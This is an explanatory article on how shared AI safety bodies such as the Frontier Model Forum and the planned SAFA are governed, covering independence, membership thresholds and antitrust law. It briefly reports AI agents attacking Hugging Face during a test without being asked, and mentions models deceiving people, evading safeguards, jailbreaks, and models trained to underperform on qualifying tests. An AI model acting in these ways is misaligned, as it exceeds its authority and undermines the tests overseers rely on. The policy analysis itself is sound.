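# Governance of shared AI safety bodies and rules for their independence

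## What a shared AI safety body is and how the 2026 plans arose

A shared AI safety body is an organisation through which competing AI developers jointly set safety standards, test models, share information about risks or accredit the outside firms that check their work. Its members are usually frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the most capable level, though where that level starts is disputed. One existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a stronger organisation with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

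Brokers, chemical makers and nuclear plant operators have run similar bodies for decades. Much the same questions come up in every trade: who may join, who votes, who pays, who counts as independent, and what happens to a member that ignores a decision.

### What rivals can share, and why they would

Information is the easiest thing for developers to share. A developer that discovers a new way to bypass its model's safeguards can warn the others before someone uses it on their models. The Forum already works this way, and its stated tasks are to identify best practices, support research and pass on information about risks. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement, its founders also promised a public library of solutions and joint progress on evaluations, the structured tests that measure what a model can do.

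Other kinds of sharing involve more money and more authority. Companies can pool tests and the computing power to run them, or pay into a common research fund. They can write a standard that all promise to meet. They can also accredit evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models or audit its safety practices, so that a pass from one means roughly the same as a pass from another.

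One reason for AI companies to help their competitors is that they share a reputation. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked the code-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own, and that similar but milder things had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that people get very scared at any hint that some in the industry might not do the right thing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

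Cost is another motive. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes scarce experts and a lot of computing, and if five companies each build the same test, they pay for it five times. Companies also have a competitive reason to coordinate. A company that holds a model back alone for three weeks of extra testing gives its rivals time to sign up customers. If every company in the group waits three weeks, none loses ground to the others. Amodei similarly argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

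The evidence for these motives is company heads' public statements, and the same facts also support a less flattering explanation. An expensive common test burdens a small developer more than a large one, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

### Three kinds of independence

Nearly everyone who debates shared AI safety bodies wants them to be independent, but "independent" can mean three things. A body is independent of its member companies if they cannot steer its findings through board seats, staff or any other means. It is independent of any single funder if it could keep operating without its largest funder. It is independent of government if officials cannot direct or overrule it.

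A body can have one of these kinds of independence and lack another. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes SAFA as an independent safety body that would operate free of government control. That makes it independent only from government, since the companies founding SAFA are the ones whose models it would judge.

More independence from government is also not always better. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually works under a government agency that can approve, change or reject those rules. The agency, here called the supervisor, has this role partly because companies may go easy on one another when they regulate themselves. Much of the 2026 story is how a plan for an SRO with a supervisor became a plan for an SRO without a supervisor.

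### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was its chief executive at the time, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He had by then spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials on an alternative.

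On July 14, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a US standards body under federal oversight, either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would have to attract world-class technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download and modify. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should be the majority.

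The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests with scores, and set thresholds on them to decide which models it covers. Any model that passed the thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its origin or whether it was open or closed. Models below the thresholds, including those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. Developers of frontier-class models would voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

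Once the body's tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Hassabis accepted that developers would help design the tests at first, but he wanted the body eventually to write tests the labs had never seen, because a developer that knows what is in a test can train a model to pass it.

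The proposal is mixed on the three kinds of independence. A majority of independent governors would give the board some distance from the companies, but federal oversight would deliberately tie it to government. Hassabis did not address independence from funders and set no limit on the share of funding that any one company could provide.

He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, and for a time Washington seemed willing to provide the oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that it stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected, and that the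 White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before September 12, the day Amodei published the essay that made the subject front-page news. Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable group of misbehaving agents might do.

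His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

A shared body belongs to the middle step, the agreement among companies. That step is also legally awkward, and Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay's direction within hours, and Hassabis referred back to his July proposal.

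On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and traced the idea to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's name, SAFA, and a plan to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. So the companies dropped the government supervisor after the federal route had closed, and nothing in this sequence suggests that they set out to avoid one.

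### What SAFA would do

Nearly everything public about SAFA goes back to that one report, which rests on unnamed people familiar with the plan. 李 gives the fullest list of its intended jobs:

- support testing by outside evaluators before a model's release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what the labs' existing voluntary promises require in practice;
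- certify independent auditors.

This is much more than the Frontier Model Forum does. An auditor that failed to get certified could lose work, and someone other than the developer would define the "rigorous testing" it had promised.

The working group had not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep doing so as models grow more complex. They wanted SAFA to add its own tests to CAISI's, but nobody had worked out how to divide the work. Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, yet the group expected Meta and many open-source developers to be left out of the first round. Some people in the industry worried that those left out would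 have no part in writing standards that might later apply to them. The group was also still discussing candidates for the top posts.

Stan adds that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers, which is the most important gap. In Hassabis's version, the state was to provide enforcement by requiring a model to pass before it goes on sale. Without the state, enforcement depends on the members' agreement and whatever embarrassment or lost business follows from breaking it. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a more general reason, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation.

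It is unclear whether SAFA has started work. No first-hand source had confirmed a launch as of early December 2026, and the companies' target window extended into early 2027.

### Where the company heads stand

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published in June 2026, calls for a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit any system above a set amount of computing power to testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The government could block a release if the results were bad enough. Private evaluators could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. Amodei sees voluntary standards as a stopgap. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that laws take time, so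 companies should set standards together in parallel. By November he had returned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined five principles for a law, including mandatory audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

Hassabis would put more of the authority in the SRO itself, with government above it. Both men want a test that a dangerous model can fail, and both want the US government to back it, so they disagree less than it seems. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he intends to spend more time on policy.

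On September 23, Altman told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needs both national and international standards, and OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global effort on systems that improve themselves. These positions don't conflict with SAFA, but they suggest that OpenAI sees an American industry body as one part of a larger international effort.

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta holds that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. This is a problem for any shared body, because a standard that binds three careful companies does little to constrain a fourth that stays out, and may even give it an advantage.

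The one text that all these companies have signed fits Zuckerberg's view best. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the voluntary accord, each company keeps strong internal controls, brings in an independent external auditor, and has a committee of its own board read the results (NEPM, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Zuckerberg supported these terms at the White House (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The terms set no common standard and name no common judge, although Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people might watch over the whole enterprise. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,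 2026).

After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the accord's signatories had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. If SAFA is not yet certifying auditors when the companies hire them, each company will choose its own without a shared standard for who is qualified.

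## How existing industry safety consortia are governed

The three companies planning SAFA already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and its rules show what these rivals accepted without a government forcing them to. The Forum is a consortium, meaning its members pool money, information and staff time but remain separate and keep competing. Other consortia have made different choices about outsiders. These consortia include a US government research group, the benchmark maker MLCommons, the Partnership on AI, and a forum where internet platforms exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist content.

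### Who controls the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations. A trade association may work for its members' common interests, while a charity, or 501(c)(3), has to serve the public. Trade associations may also lobby, but the Forum's *Our mission* rules that out. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, kept to this policy before a US House subcommittee in June, declining to argue for particular laws in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). The testimony also named six Forum members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

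To join the Forum, a company has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The standard therefore rises as the field advances, but a developer several months behind the leaders can still meet it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in September 2024, also listed conditions on applicants' conduct. An applicant had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for handling them, and show that its own safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. It also had to support outside evaluations and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The page listed no penalty for a member that later dropped these practices and no procedure for expelling one.

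Each member company of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces (*Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*). The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. At least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, and none has a research title.

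The same tax return lists five voting directors, four of them as "independent". Those four appear to be the appointees of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the fifth appears to be Meserole, whom the Forum pays. On the US tax form, a director generally counts as independent if she takes no pay from the organisation and has no significant business dealings with it, whoever her employer is. A board can therefore accurately report four independent directors out of five even if all four work for member companies, so the figure does not show whether a safety body is independent of the companies it deals with.

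The directors have final authority, since the return records no board decision that needs the members' approval. Neither the return nor the Forum's governance page specifies the majority required for a decision. On a board of six, a simple majority rule would let any four companies overrule the other two, while a unanimity rule would let any one company block the rest.

All but about $1,100 of the Forum's $2,001,096 in revenue that year came from membership dues. Four companies had directors at the time, so the total is consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 each. The annual report gives revenue of $3 million for the following year, which would also fit that fee with six members. If the members do pay equally, no company supplies more than a sixth of the budget, and the Forum could survive losing any one of them. Equal dues do not protect it on questions where the six share an interest, because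 it could not survive losing them all.

The first return also shows how new the Forum was. It spent $202,278 on outside lawyers, about a fifth of all its spending, and hired no one besides Meserole until March 2024. It had a conflict-of-interest policy, under which directors sign a statement every year, but no whistleblower policy and no independently audited accounts. It may well have added both since.

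### The advisory board that disappeared

The Frontier Model Forum planned to give outsiders a formal role through an advisory board. In 2023, its *Our purpose* promised to set up the board "over the coming months" to help guide strategy and draw on a range of backgrounds. The founders repeated the promise that October in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. In September 2024, the Forum's website still described a future global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society.

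By September 2026, that sentence no longer appeared on the Forum's governance page, which now mentions only the executive director and an operating board of member representatives. The annual report lists no advisers either. Three years after its launch, the Forum had no visible outside body with even the right to be consulted.

The Frontier Model Forum invites comments from anyone until December 21, 2026 on *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a common method for rating jailbreaks, or repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and include what it finds relevant in the next version. Outside experts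 may well improve the method this way, but they have no vote on it, and the Forum has not promised to explain why it rejects a suggestion.

### How Forum members exchange information

In March 2025 all the member companies signed an agreement to share information about risks. It covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts;
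- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

Before the information-sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum briefed members on work that one of them had published, including Anthropic's research on jailbreaks, and made sure that the right researchers at the other companies heard about it, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Extending this to confidential material took about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, who had to settle what rivals could tell one another without breaking competition law or giving away trade secrets.

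The agreement also limits how a recipient may use shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, detecting threats and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. A company that learns how a rival's model was jailbroken may train its own model to refuse similar requests, but it may not use information about a rival's new capability to build a better product. These limits make sharing less risky for the company that shares first, though a breach would be hard to detect from outside because engineers cannot easily forget what they have read.

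Members share information under what Meserole called a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", and a member that withholds a dangerous finding does not seem to break any rule. The agreement's full text might contain stronger terms, but it is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a post on an online discussion site. The voluntary terms may help explain why Meta belongs to the Forum even though Zuckerberg opposes common standards.

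The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used shared material to prepare guidance and test data on prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. By May, it was crediting the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. These statements make it likely that members share substantive material, but they include no count of reports, breakdown by company or example that an outsider could check. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six firms contribute or two supply most of the material.

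The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government that something has gone wrong. It argues that companies would hold back if telling a rival about a near miss triggered a legal duty to tell a regulator. Aviation regulators have long protected some voluntary reports for the same reason. The argument is a good one, but the separation means that a pattern of near misses could be well known inside six companies and unknown to everyone else. The Forum plans to extend sharing to other frontier developers and is exploring what it could appropriately share with governments, which would reduce this problem.

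In his June testimony, Meserole advised policymakers to build on existing channels because he thought this would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Within months, three of the Forum's six members were planning SAFA. The plan is compatible with his advice if SAFA sets standards and the Forum keeps passing messages, but the companies evidently did not think the Forum could do both jobs as it stood.

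### From an outside administrator to the Forum itself

The AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research on frontier models, was at first more independent of the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI funded it in October 2023, together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in running joint projects, administered the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed that it did so independently. The plan also included an advisory board, according to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*.

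The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. One result was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with original photographs, that the research group SecureBio wrote to find out whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Developers have a commercial interest in how hard such a test is and what score counts as worrying, which is a reason not to let them choose the grantees.

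In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* confirms that the Forum has managed the money directly since then. The Forum awarded the second round that November, giving more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the rest of the fund will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent bottlenecks. The annual report puts the whole fund at $12 million, so at most about $2.8 million remains before running costs.

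The Forum, whose board consists of AI companies, now chooses who gets money to study AI companies' models. It took on this role because Meridian closed, not because it wanted control, and nothing suggests that it has steered grants away from awkward questions. But the fund's independence rested on a contract with one small organisation, and no rule required the Forum to find another outsider when that organisation closed. Proposals for a pooled assessment fund, which would pay evaluators from a common pot, would need a rule for replacing an outside administrator that closes.

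### The consortium at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, announced a consortium in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), and more than 280 organisations joined. In 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium to reflect its wider goals, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. It now has six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, with an emphasis on innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of a broader shift in AI policy under the Trump administration, which had already removed "safety" from the name of the institute that became CAISI.

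Companies, universities and other groups apply to join by sending a letter of interest explaining what expertise, products, data or models they would contribute. NIST expected to review applications about twice a year, starting in June 2026. Successful applicants sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outside partners. NIST can use separate terms to admit organisations that the law bars from signing one. It does not promise to use what participants offer.

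In this consortium, the agency holds the authority that company directors hold at the Forum. That keeps any single developer from controlling the consortium, but it exposes the work to changes of government. When NIST widened the scope, existing members did not have to reapply, but MeriTalk reports that they had to sign an amendment accepting the change. An organisation that had joined to work on safety could accept the new purpose or leave. The consortium has no role in approving models. Its members help NIST develop measurement methods, and a developer that ignores the results breaks no commitment.

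### MLCommons and the Partnership on AI

MLCommons, a non-profit association, grew out of a group of engineers who wanted a fair way to compare the speed of machine-learning hardware. When it launched in December 2020, its founding board had representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and Vijay Janapa Reddi, a Harvard professor who had helped create the speed tests. Members' dues support the work, and working groups of engineers and academics draft the benchmarks, aiming for consensus.

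MLCommons' main safety product is AILuminate, released in December 2024. The benchmark tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts across twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm, and assigns one of five grades based on the share of unsafe answers. MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice and keeps the others secret.

MLCommons also has leverage over companies that take part in its speed tests, because it can invalidate results that break the rules and hardware makers use these scores to sell chips. Competitors examine one another's submissions before publication. This peer review works partly because rivals have a strong incentive to find each other's mistakes. It works less well when all of them would gain from an easier test.

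The Partnership on AI gave outsiders far more seats. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a charity in 2016, and Apple joined as a founding member soon after. In January 2017 it named a board of thirteen, with seven people from those companies and six others. The six included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, and the economist Jason Furman. Another was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, which was a non-profit at the time but was already building AI. Companies and charitable foundations have funded the Partnership.

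The Partnership's members include news organisations, universities and advocacy groups as well as developers. Together they write voluntary guidance on subjects such as labelling synthetic media and releasing large models safely. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change how member companies behaved or get them to consult civil society systematically. Although this is one member's view, it suggests a limit to what board seats can achieve. Outsiders held six of the thirteen votes, which gave them real influence over what the Partnership published but not over whether Facebook or Google acted on it.

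### A shared database that outsiders cannot inspect

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is the closest precedent for the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 and later turned it into a separate charity with its own staff. Member companies fund it and fill its operating board. To join, a platform must ban terrorist content in its terms of service, have a way to receive and act on reports, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights.

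GIFCT's best-known tool is a database of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from an image or video, and the kinds that platforms use also match slightly altered copies. When a member company finds a video that breaks its own rules and falls within GIFCT's shared definition of terrorist content, it uploads the hash and a label for the type of content, but not the video itself. It doesn't need approval from another company or an outside reviewer to add the entry. Other members compare their users' posts against the database and apply their own policies to any matches.

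The database serves its purpose of sharing hashes quickly. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people uploaded edited copies of the video faster than moderators could watch them. Facebook used the database to share hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions.

Sharing entries quickly also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a news report or footage of a war crime, several platforms can remove the same video at once, and the person who posted it may never learn that a shared list was involved. Even with the whole database, an outsider would see only strings of characters and could not judge the entries without the original files. Members can check an entry against a matching upload on their own service, but users and independent researchers have no comparable way to check.

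GIFCT has an independent advisory committee with members from governments, international organisations, universities and civil society. The committee can recommend priorities and criticise the companies' plans, but it has no vote on the operating board and does not approve or delete hashes. In July 2020, Human Rights Watch and other rights groups wrote to GIFCT's new director that having governments on the committee could let officials press for removals without going through the courts. They also objected that outsiders could not audit the database. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek argued more broadly that when platforms pool decisions about speech, they gain power together while each becomes harder to hold responsible.

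In response to some of this, GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR. The assessment, published in 2021, warned among other things that the database focused too heavily on Islamist groups. This happened because the database originally relied on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT then widened it to cover material such as attackers' manifestos. Advice can evidently change what such a body does, but in this case the companies on the board decided how much to change.

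A bad entry in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange does less direct harm than an error by GIFCT, since a mistaken jailbreak report mostly wastes engineers' time. A body that certified auditors, as SAFA might, would be more like GIFCT because its errors would affect people outside the membership.

### Votes and advice compared

| Body | Legal form | Who governs | Who pays | What members share | Hold over members | Role of outsiders |
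|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Trade association | One director per member company | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | No published penalty | Public comment |
| NIST consortium | Research contracts with a federal agency | NIST | The agency, with members contributing work and materials | Expertise, data, models | Terms of the contract | The agency decides; members contribute |
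| MLCommons | Non-profit association | Board, mostly from companies at its founding | Members | Benchmarks and test data | Can invalidate a test result | One of six founding directors |
| Partnership on AI | Charity | Board mixing companies and others | Companies and foundations | Research and guidance | Guidance is voluntary | Six of thirteen directors in 2017 |
| GIFCT | Charity | Board of member companies | Member companies | Hashes of terrorist content | Each platform decides what to remove | Advisory committee without a vote |

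Four of these bodies have boards. Two of them, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, had voting directors from outside the companies on their first boards. Outsiders did not hold a majority on either board, and the only outsider at MLCommons was a professor who had helped to build the product. The other two, the Frontier Model Forum and GIFCT, reserved every company-appointed seat for members and gave outsiders an advisory role at most.

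The kind of work these bodies do may partly explain the split. Legal form does not, since GIFCT and the Partnership are both charities. The Partnership, which produces guidance that companies are free to ignore, gave outsiders the most votes, while the two bodies that handle confidential material about attacks kept outsiders off their boards. Secrecy is a fair reason to limit who reads a jailbreak report, but a weaker reason to exclude outsiders from decisions about budgets, membership or grantees, which do not require access to the report.

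## Who may join, and what competition law allows

The Frontier Model Forum's entry rule determines little more than who pays dues and who reads the shared reports. When a body writes standards that companies must meet, its entry rule also determines who pays to meet them and who votes on them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, warns that established developers would therefore want to set the entry threshold to their own advantage. They could set it low, so that small rivals have to pay for tests they can hardly afford, or high, so that those rivals have no vote on standards they will have to meet once they grow. Competition law also affects this choice, because rivals who write rules together and exclude others can look much like a cartel.

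### Compute, money and capability

The simplest membership rule is a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Thomas would admit any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a level that only a handful of models on the market had reached by July 2026. The EU's AI Act uses the same kind of threshold, set at 10²⁵ operations.

A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens (word fragments). A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens takes about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts its developer inside the boundary. Training the same model on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations and leave the developer outside, although the two models would probably be almost equally capable.

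A developer knows this number before training begins, so it is easy to plan around. But it measures scale, not ability. Better training methods produce more ability from each operation, and a company can train a low-compute model on a high-compute model's answers.

A bill in Congress would also classify developers by revenue and AI spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the bill covers only developers that pass the same 10²⁶ floor. A covered developer is "large" if it has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months, affiliates included. It is "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and each tier brings heavier duties. Auditors already check revenue and spending, so these figures are fairly hard to fake. But because a developer must meet both conditions,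 a laboratory that spends $5 billion and has no revenue would stay in the lightest tier.

Hassabis would instead use benchmark scores, and Thomas also wants a capability test to replace the compute count eventually. The body's real concern is capability, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing, and a developer that wants to stay outside can train its model to do badly on the qualifying questions.

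### Who should own the threshold

Companies will adapt to any published number. They can stop training just short of it, split the work into a first run and a later upgrade, or divide the spending among related firms. The FRONTIER Act deals with some of this by adding substantial later modifications to the original run and affiliates' spending to the developer's own. Even then, someone has to define an affiliate. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes, and the two also compete. Amodei himself concedes that limits on the inputs to training may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

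Thomas would therefore combine the fixed threshold with case-by-case designation, so that an official could bring in a company plainly set up to avoid the rules. Most developers would know whether the rules applied to them, and an official would judge the few that had arranged to avoid the threshold. Competitors could use this power to burden a rival or leave out a friend, so Thomas gives it to the government supervisor, along with the job of updating the threshold. The SRO would only give expert advice.

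The FRONTIER Act similarly gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce control of the thresholds. The Office of Rep. Trahan mentions a power to raise them but none to lower them. Raising them would spare small developers as computing gets cheaper, but an official who could only raise them could not respond if smaller models became dangerous. SAFA has no supervisor and would set its own threshold, so the companies that gain most from where it is set would control it.

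### Start-ups, open models and foreign companies

Thomas thinks start-ups that build frontier models should be members, so that someone represents their interests. He expects the cost of taking part to be tiny compared with the cost of training. Amodei prefers to exempt small firms. In a post that The Code reproduces, he wrote that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He added that Anthropic has asked for stricter tests of frontier models than of weaker ones, which would help challengers. An exempt start-up avoids the cost of membership but has no vote, so if it grows past the threshold, it has to meet standards its larger rivals wrote.

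A developer that releases an open model cannot recall it or control who runs it. Thomas would put the duties on the companies that deploy open models in the United States. The supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and deployers would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. Open-model developers would have no part in the SRO. Hassabis wanted them represented on the board, which seems fairer, since the test results could determine whether anyone may use their models commercially. Without a supervisor, SAFA would also need someone else to run and pay for such a register.

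Under Thomas's proposal, foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules but could not vote on them. A law could forbid cloud providers and resellers to offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified it, though a determined individual would still find a way to use it. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. These are good reasons to exclude a Chinese developer from sensitive tests, but they are weaker for Canada's Cohere, which could vote on a general standard without seeing classified material. Amodei's plan for coordination among companies in democratic countries would at least allow Cohere to take part. In the long run, Thomas favours an idea from Google under which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals.

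### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies only to agreements. A company that delays a model on its own doesn't break it, even if it hopes that others will follow. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a November 30 post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which it could do without anyone's permission.

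Courts treat agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They condemn some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A pause is, in form, an agreement to stop making and releasing products, so a court could well find it illegal per se, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

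Safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition is good, and a trade could not decide otherwise for itself. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who aren't customers. A company's lawyers still have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

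### The protection for joint research and standards bodies

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, a court must weigh a research venture's effects before condemning it, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are liable only for actual damages if they lose a lawsuit. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information.

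The Act does not cover agreements that restrict what the partners produce or market outside the venture, or that divide a market between them. It also excludes most agreements that limit a partner's other research, which matters even more for AI because training a new model is research. An agreement to slow training would probably fall outside the Act on two grounds.

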